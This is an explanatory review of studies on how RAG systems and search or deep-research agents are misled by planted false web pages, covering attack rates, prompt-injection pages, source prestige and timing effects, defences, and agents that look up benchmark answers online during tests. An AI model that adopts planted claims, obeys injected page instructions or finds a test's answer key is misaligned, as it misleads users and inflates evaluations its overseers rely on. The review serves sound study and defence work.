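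ReliableRAG turns the documents into short facts of the form subject, relation and object. A language model rates the credibility of each fact from 0 to 10. The system then ranks the facts by

$$R=\alpha\cdot\Phi+(1-\alpha)\cdot\eta$$

where Φ is the similarity between the fact and the question together with the facts already chosen, η is the credibility rating, and α is 0.4. At each step, another model picks the next fact from the top of this ranking, until the chain is long enough to answer the question.

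Jiang and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In the "ideal" setting they gave the system the correct labels, with a credibility of 10 for genuine documents and 1 for planted ones. In the other setting, the system had to estimate credibility itself. These are the exact-match scores with Llama 3 8B as the generator:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 18.9 | 16.1 | 2.7 |
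| Plain RAG, no planted document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Plain RAG, one planted document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Removing documents with low estimated credibility | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG without its evaluation step | 37.8 | 30.1 | 17.2 |
| ReliableRAG, estimated credibility | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG, labels given | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

All rows for ReliableRAG and for removing documents include one planted document. With plain RAG, a single planted document lowered the HotpotQA score from 49.9 to 19.3, almost as low as with no documents. Each HotpotQA question came with only ten genuine documents, so the planted one didn't have to compete with millions of others. The drop is therefore more a measure of whether a false document misleads the generator than of how often a real search would return one.

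The scores with labels measure how well ReliableRAG works when it is told which documents are false, which isn't possible in practice. With estimated credibility instead of labels, it scored 13 points lower on HotpotQA. There it beat simply removing suspicious documents by 1.7 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions, though its leads on the other datasets were larger.

Detecting falsehoods seems to account for less than half of ReliableRAG's improvement over plain RAG. Without the evaluation step, ReliableRAG scored 37.8, 30.1 and 17.2 on the three datasets. Adding estimated credibility changed these scores by +2.5, −0.2 and +2.3 points. Breaking documents into facts and choosing them step by step probably helps with difficult questions whether or not a document is false. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, ReliableRAG with a planted document beat plain RAG without one. The main comparison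 has no ReliableRAG scores for clean documents, so we can't tell from it how much the method helps there or how much it loses by rejecting true facts.

The method's weak point is its credibility rating. Jiang and colleagues measured how well the rating separates genuine from planted material by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine item is rated higher than a randomly chosen planted one. Guessing would give 0.5. The rating model reached 0.86 for whole documents but only 0.67 for single facts, although rating single facts is the method's main innovation. The score for single facts is lower partly because true facts in planted documents are labelled as planted, so rating them highly counts as a mistake.

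The prompt has the rating model judge each fact using its own knowledge, so the method assumes that this knowledge is enough to recognise false claims. The model can reject the prompt's example claim that Albert Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, but it has no such basis for judging claims about events after its training ended.

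## 2025 to 2026: agents that search for themselves

If a model can't tell from its own knowledge whether a document is true, it could look for a second source. Search agents can do this. They are language models that can call a search tool repeatedly, writing their own queries, reading the results, and deciding whether to search again or answer. Deep research agents, such as Google's Gemini Deep Research, search for longer and then write a report with citations.

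This freedom also lets an early error spread to later searches. Suppose someone asks an agent where the winner of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature was born, and its first search returns the false page about Haruki Murakami. If the agent relies on the page, it will next search for Murakami's birthplace, and genuine pages will give Kyoto. The answer will be wrong even though the source for the last step is accurate. One more search about the prize would probably have led to Abdulrazak Gurnah, who was born in Zanzibar.

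The documents an agent reads depend on its queries, and a false page can change both its later queries and when it stops searching. A fixed set of documents is therefore no longer a sufficient test. Testers have to control the search environment by inserting pages into real search results, building a closed corpus, or having a language model write the results.

### One unreliable page among real results

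*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds one bad page to the results of a real Google search. Its 300 test cases cover five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation, and prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions aimed at the model. The questions are harmless. GPT-4.1-mini writes the bad page, and the software places it after the five real results of the agent's first search. Later searches return only real pages. The attack success rate here is the share of runs in which the reply shows the harm the case was designed to produce.

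The latest version, published at ICML 2026, covers 17 models and three search setups. With GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 90.5% when software searched once for the user's exact words, 77.8% when the model could run up to three searches itself, and 57.4% in a deep research system that split the question into parts. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches, at 4.6%.

These rates are high partly because of how Dong and colleagues chose the cases. They kept a case only if its bad page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and that model behaved well without the page. Only 60 of 318 candidate misinformation cases passed this filter. An unreliable page not selected this way would probably do less harm.

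Misinformation was the most successful of the five risks. In the deep research system with GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 9.4% for prompt injection. One reason may be that some questions are about products that seem to be invented, such as a migraine drug called Neurozap. Real search results can't refute a claim about a drug that doesn't exist, so the agent has only the bad page to rely on. A careful agent would still point out that it found only one source.

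### A ready-made answer against the records

*DRNoise* (2026) ensures that the agent can find the evidence against the false page. Each of its 100 tasks has a closed collection of documents, most of them irrelevant to the task and taken from an existing benchmark. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. A directory linking vendor codes to company names, combined with records of certificate dates and arrival times, shows that the answer is Brindle Components. A separate chain of payment and gate records leads to the same answer, but no genuine document states it outright.

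The researchers ran every task twice. The second time, they added one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer directly, in this case a trade magazine's review naming Orison Fabrication. Besides accuracy, they report conditional deference:

$$\text{conditional deference}=\frac{|C\cap D|}{|C|}$$

C is the set of tasks that the agent solved without the false document, and D is the set on which it gave the false document's answer. The measure resembles the parametric override rate, except that the baseline is a successful search instead of the model's memory. These are the averages of three runs, in per cent:

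| Model | Correct without false document | Correct with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points because it had solved few tasks to begin with. The other four models lost between 66 and 88 points to a single document. GPT-5.4 lost 48 points when run in MiroFlow, a different agent program.

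*DRNoise* attributes the losses to "verification inertia", meaning that agents accept a direct answer without checking it properly against the underlying records. In one set of runs, the false document reduced GPT-5.4's average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks on which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. Without the false document, it solved 81% of the tasks, so it often didn't need a complete chain, perhaps because it could combine parts of two chains or choose among a few candidates.

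A test without any searching gives better evidence. When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, it answered all 100 tasks correctly, and 91 when the false document was added. In the search test, the false document had changed its answer from right to wrong on 68 tasks. At least 59 of those 68 must be among the 91, so the model could resolve most of these contradictions once it had all the records.

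The paper describes the problem with a simple equation:

$$d=(1-r)\,\delta_0+r\,\delta_1$$

Here d is the probability that the agent gives the false answer, and r is the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops. δ₀ is the probability of the false answer if it finds no refutation, and δ₁ is the probability if it does. Now take an agent that always answers correctly once it has a refutation, but needs m successful searches to assemble one. If it stops with probability s before each search and then repeats the false answer, the equation becomes

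$$d=1-(1-s)^m$$

With m = 4 and s = 0.2, the agent gives the false answer 59% of the time. Allowing it more searches makes no difference, because it stops on its own. These values are illustrative, and the paper doesn't estimate them for real agents.

An agent can also fail when it searches for longer and finds evidence against its answer. In one run, GPT-5.4 retrieved a record showing that a shipment from Rook Machining was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. It retrieved the same record again two searches later, but still named Rook as the supplier whose deliveries were all on time. It made nine searches, compared with five when it solved the task without the false document. The researchers chose this run as an example, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

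In the main test of *DRNoise*, the document that gives a direct answer is always wrong and the records are always right. An agent that distrusted every such document would therefore score perfectly, but on the real web it would waste effort checking many accurate ones. The benchmark measures whether agents check a convenient answer when they should, but not whether they avoid unnecessary checks.

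### When the search tool returns nothing reliable

In *DRNoise*, a persistent agent can always recover the truth. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tests whether an agent says so when it can't. It replaces the search engine with a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which writes one document in reply to each query. The study controls three properties of these documents: trustworthiness (whether the source looks credible), relevance (whether the document addresses the query) and factuality (whether its claims are true). It sets one property to 0%, 50% or 100% and keeps the other two at 100%.

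The study tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose answers are hard to find without a long search. Six of the systems were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano with different amounts of reasoning, and the other six were small open agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In each run, the system answered correctly, answered incorrectly, abstained, reached the limit of 100 searches, or replied without a properly marked answer.

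Warning signs about the source had little effect on agents' answers. Given true documents, Search-R1, an open agent, answered between 78% and 80% of the questions correctly however disreputable the website looked, and its abstention rate hardly changed. This suggests that the agent would also rely on false documents from the same websites.

The systems differed more when the documents were irrelevant. Search-R1's rate of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2% when every document was irrelevant. SpiqaDR, another open agent, abstained in 38.0% of runs with irrelevant documents, but in only 15.2% of runs with relevant but false ones. DR-Tulu gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs with irrelevant documents and 59.1% of runs with relevant but false ones. As in the tests with fixed documents, relevant but false documents were harder to reject than irrelevant ones.

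To give credit for declining, Rousseau and colleagues define a reliability-aware score (RAS):

$$\mathrm{RAS}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{correct answer}\\ 1-\rho & \text{abstention or search limit reached}\\ 0 & \text{wrong or unmarked answer}\end{cases}$$

ρ is the product of the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and factual. If half the documents are false and the other two properties are at 100%, declining earns half a point. If all are false, it earns a full point. The table gives average scores for four systems. Cost counts each generated token as 1, each input token as 0.25 and each search as 500:

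| System | Correct, quality 100% | Correct, quality 0% | RAS, quality 0% | Cost, quality 100% | Cost, quality 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1,700 | 3,000 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 8,900 | 26,400 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 34,300 | 55,600 |
| Search-R1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2,800 | 5,200 |

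"Quality 0%" averages results from three kinds of documents: true ones that look untrustworthy, irrelevant ones, and false ones. Search-R1 and GPT-5-mini with low reasoning were right about equally often on bad documents, but their values in the RAS column differ because most of Search-R1's remaining replies were confident mistakes.

The score overrates GPT-5-mini with high reasoning, which ranks first. In 62.7% of runs with untrustworthy-looking sources, the model reached the limit of 100 searches, so a user would have waited through all of them and received no answer. The formula counts this as an explicit abstention. But the model also reached the limit in 32.0% of runs when all the documents were good, so much of its apparent caution had nothing to do with their quality.

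*DeepStress* also shows why tests of agents need a no-retrieval baseline. Given only false documents, GPT-5-mini with medium reasoning still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero. A run without searching confirmed that the models could answer many of the HotpotQA questions from training alone.

The documents did not always match their labels. Three people checked a sample of 50, and 13 of their 69 ratings of supposedly true documents were "not factual". Some of the errors at full quality may therefore come from mislabeled documents. At 50% factuality, *DeepStress* has the same limitation as the MIRAGE test, because the false documents mostly don't agree with one another and an agent can find the truth by looking for consistency.

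### False conclusions in research reports

A report can mention a false claim without accepting it, so a test of deep research agents has to look at what the report concludes. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the false-conclusion adoption rate (FCAR), the share of completed reports that endorse a chosen false conclusion. Quoting or refuting that conclusion doesn't count as endorsing it.

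For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4 Pro invent a specific false conclusion and write documents supporting it. One task asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. The false documents recommend a new command in the chemistry program Gaussian and claim that 92% of research groups in the field already use it. The researchers checked every false conclusion by hand and kept a document only if five language models with search access all classified it as misleading. This left 5,933 documents.

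The experiments covered two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. Without false documents, no report reached the chosen conclusion, as expected for such specific invented claims. With one false document in the search results, 54.7% of reports reached it. With two to five, the rate was between 58.3% and 61.0%, so additional false documents had little further effect.

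The source mattered more, with a rate of 61.0% when the documents came from supposedly prestigious institutions and 46.2% when they came from obscure ones. The rate was also 61.0% when the documents looked like scientific papers, compared with 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. *DRNoise* found a similar but less regular pattern. Presenting the false answer as an anonymous forum post lowered GPT-5.4's conditional deference from 84.0% to 54.3%, but an official audit report was no more persuasive than the trade magazine. References and an objective tone had no such effect in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, but the passages there didn't name a publisher.

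Placing the false documents at the start, middle or end of the search results changed the rate by less than 2 points. This applies only to documents the search has already returned. On the open web, a page's rank still determines whether it is among the ten results the agent receives.

Timing had the largest effect. The rate was 40.5% when the false documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before the agent wrote its report. Later searches therefore seem to protect against early errors, although the Murakami example might suggest otherwise. They may turn up contrary evidence, or merely add so much other material that the false claim drops out.

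As with planted documents, the adoption rate is the product of how often the agents retrieved a false document and how often they then believed it, and Zhu and colleagues report both. These are the percentages with up to three documents in the style of papers from prestigious institutions:

| System and model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted the conclusion once retrieved | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
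| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94.0 | 80.9 | 76.0 |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72.0 | 76.4 | 55.0 |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97.0 | 61.9 | 60.0 |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96.0 | 67.7 | 65.0 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92.0 | 65.2 | 60.0 |

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker seems much more robust than DeerFlow, but most of the 21-point gap arises because WebThinker's searches returned the false documents less often. Of the three gaps between the two systems, only this one is statistically significant.

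Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three, so additional documents did matter for this system. It was also much more sensitive to the institution, adopting the false conclusion in 54% of reports for prestigious institutions and 8% for obscure ones. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the false documents as local sources, as a user would supply files. An agent may reasonably trust its user's files more than a web page, so these rates are hard to compare with the others.

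### Stronger models and longer searches

Stronger models resist bad documents better in some tests but not in others. In *SafeSearch*, the choice of model mattered a great deal, and models that reason before answering generally did better. In *DeepStress*, the GPT-5 models declined to answer far more often than most of the small open agents when the documents were bad. But Zhu and colleagues found no consistent relation between adoption and general ability. Of their three models, the one in the middle of a widely used capability ranking had the lowest adoption rate in both systems. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 did the tasks equally well without the false document, but their conditional deference differed by 16 points.

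One possible explanation is that general ability helps a model notice a page that looks suspicious or contradicts what it knows. It helps less when the false page looks ordinary and concerns facts that no model could have learned in training, as in *DRNoise*. The studies share too few models to test this explanation.

For the effect of longer searches, the best evidence is an experiment by Dong and colleagues. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a limit of three, six or nine searches, and either let it stop when it wanted or made it use them all. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

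| Set-up | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own searches, may stop early | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Own searches, must use all | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

A higher search limit alone didn't help the simpler agent, because it stopped after a few searches anyway. When it had to keep searching, it became safer than the deep research system with the same number of searches. This agrees with the idea in *DRNoise* that agents stop too soon. However, *SafeSearch* returns the bad page only in the first search, so later searches add only real results. More searching would probably help less if the same false page kept coming back, and it mainly raises the cost if every result is bad, as in the extreme settings of *DeepStress*.

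### Warnings and checks

Telling an agent to be careful helps somewhat. In *SafeSearch*, a reminder that websites may be unreliable had little effect. In *DRNoise*, a general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching lowered GPT-5.4's conditional deference from 84.0% to 69.1%. Zhu and colleagues gave DeerFlow a more detailed prompt that told the agent to base important claims on primary or independent sources. Adoption rates fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

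A much more specific instruction in *DRNoise* lowered conditional deference to 19.8%. It warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to trust the records if the two conflicted. The researchers acknowledge that this amounts to telling the agent what the false document looks like. The drop shows that GPT-5.4 could have done the checking, but a developer usually won't know in advance what form a falsehood will take.

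Other defences add a separate checker. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini screen the search results before the agent saw them. It caught only 44.2% of the bad pages, but this roughly halved the attack success rate. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent search for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and correct the text, which lowered adoption to between 20% and 58%. Combining this check with the careful prompt lowered adoption to as little as 15%, but with Intern-S1-Pro the combination gave 62%, worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same pool of results as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

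In both studies, models failed to guard against falsehoods that they could detect when detection was their only task. The three models in Zhu and colleagues' agents were among the five that had classified every document as misleading. But the researchers rewrote or discarded any document that a model had accepted, so selection produced the perfect detection rate. That rate also doesn't measure how many genuine pages the models would have rejected. The adoption rate has a similar gap, because a defence that deleted true claims along with false ones would score just as well.

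### Simulated and live searches

Each of these environments gives up some realism for control. *DRNoise* has a fixed corpus, so other researchers can repeat the test exactly. But its false document answers the question almost in the question's own words, and GPT-5.4's searches returned it in all 100 tasks. In *DeepStress*, every search produces one newly written document, so two agents never read the same evidence, and an agent can't compare several results of one search. Dong and colleagues use real search results, as do Zhu and colleagues, and these change over time. Dong and colleagues saved theirs to reuse across models, though they ran the Claude 4.5 models two months after the others.

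None of the four studies estimates how often agents meet a convincing false page in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 search results for plausible user questions, and GPT-4.1 classified 4.3% of them as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. They also put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to Qwen3-8B with and without search. Its answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky treatment. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

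Research reports are also hard to grade because each may contain hundreds of claims, whereas *DRNoise* uses questions with short answers that software can compare with a reference. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a judge model about only one conclusion. Its verdicts agreed with human ones on 99.7% of 300 reports. But the adoption rate covers only that conclusion, so a report that rejects the false conclusion could still repeat an invented statistic from the same document.

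A user may not notice the problem either. When agents in *SafeSearch* made their own searches, GPT-4.1-mini rated their replies slightly more helpful with the bad page (92.2 out of 100) than without it (91.4).

### When the agent finds the answer key

An agent with access to the live web can also find the test itself and look up the answers while taking it, whereas the models that already knew RGB's answers had learned them in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem on six sets of medical questions. It distinguishes search results that point to a benchmark's website, pages that contain the question or its source text, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

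Their main subject was Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions that many websites reproduce, the agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of these right. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, its provisional answer was correct in 8% of cases at the step where it came across a leaked answer, and in 90% one step later.

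Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raises scores by up to 4%. Their highest estimate is for 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, and it seems too high. It matches the difference between the agent's overall accuracy, 24.8%, and its accuracy on the questions with no sign of contamination, 20.8%. But the agent found the answer itself for only three of the 149 questions, which could raise its score by at most 2 points. The questions with and without signs of contamination may simply differ in difficulty. On MedMCQA, leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowers accuracy from about 87% to 85%. Blocking the leaking pages and running the same questions again would give a better estimate.

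Leakage can be frequent and still inflate scores very little. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. These questions were so easy for it that search could add little. Leaks matter more on difficult questions, which developers also use to compare their best systems.

The same problem could make agents look more robust to misleading documents than they are. The *SafeSearch* cases and the false documents by Zhu and colleagues are on public websites. An agent that takes either test in future might find the published files, which identify the claim as false, and reject the claim for that reason. Wang and colleagues recommend restricting access to test questions, publishing agents' full search records so that others can look for leaks, and running tests in an isolated collection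 of documents. Isolation is the most reliable of these measures, but it removes the changing and unpredictable search results that agents face in practice.
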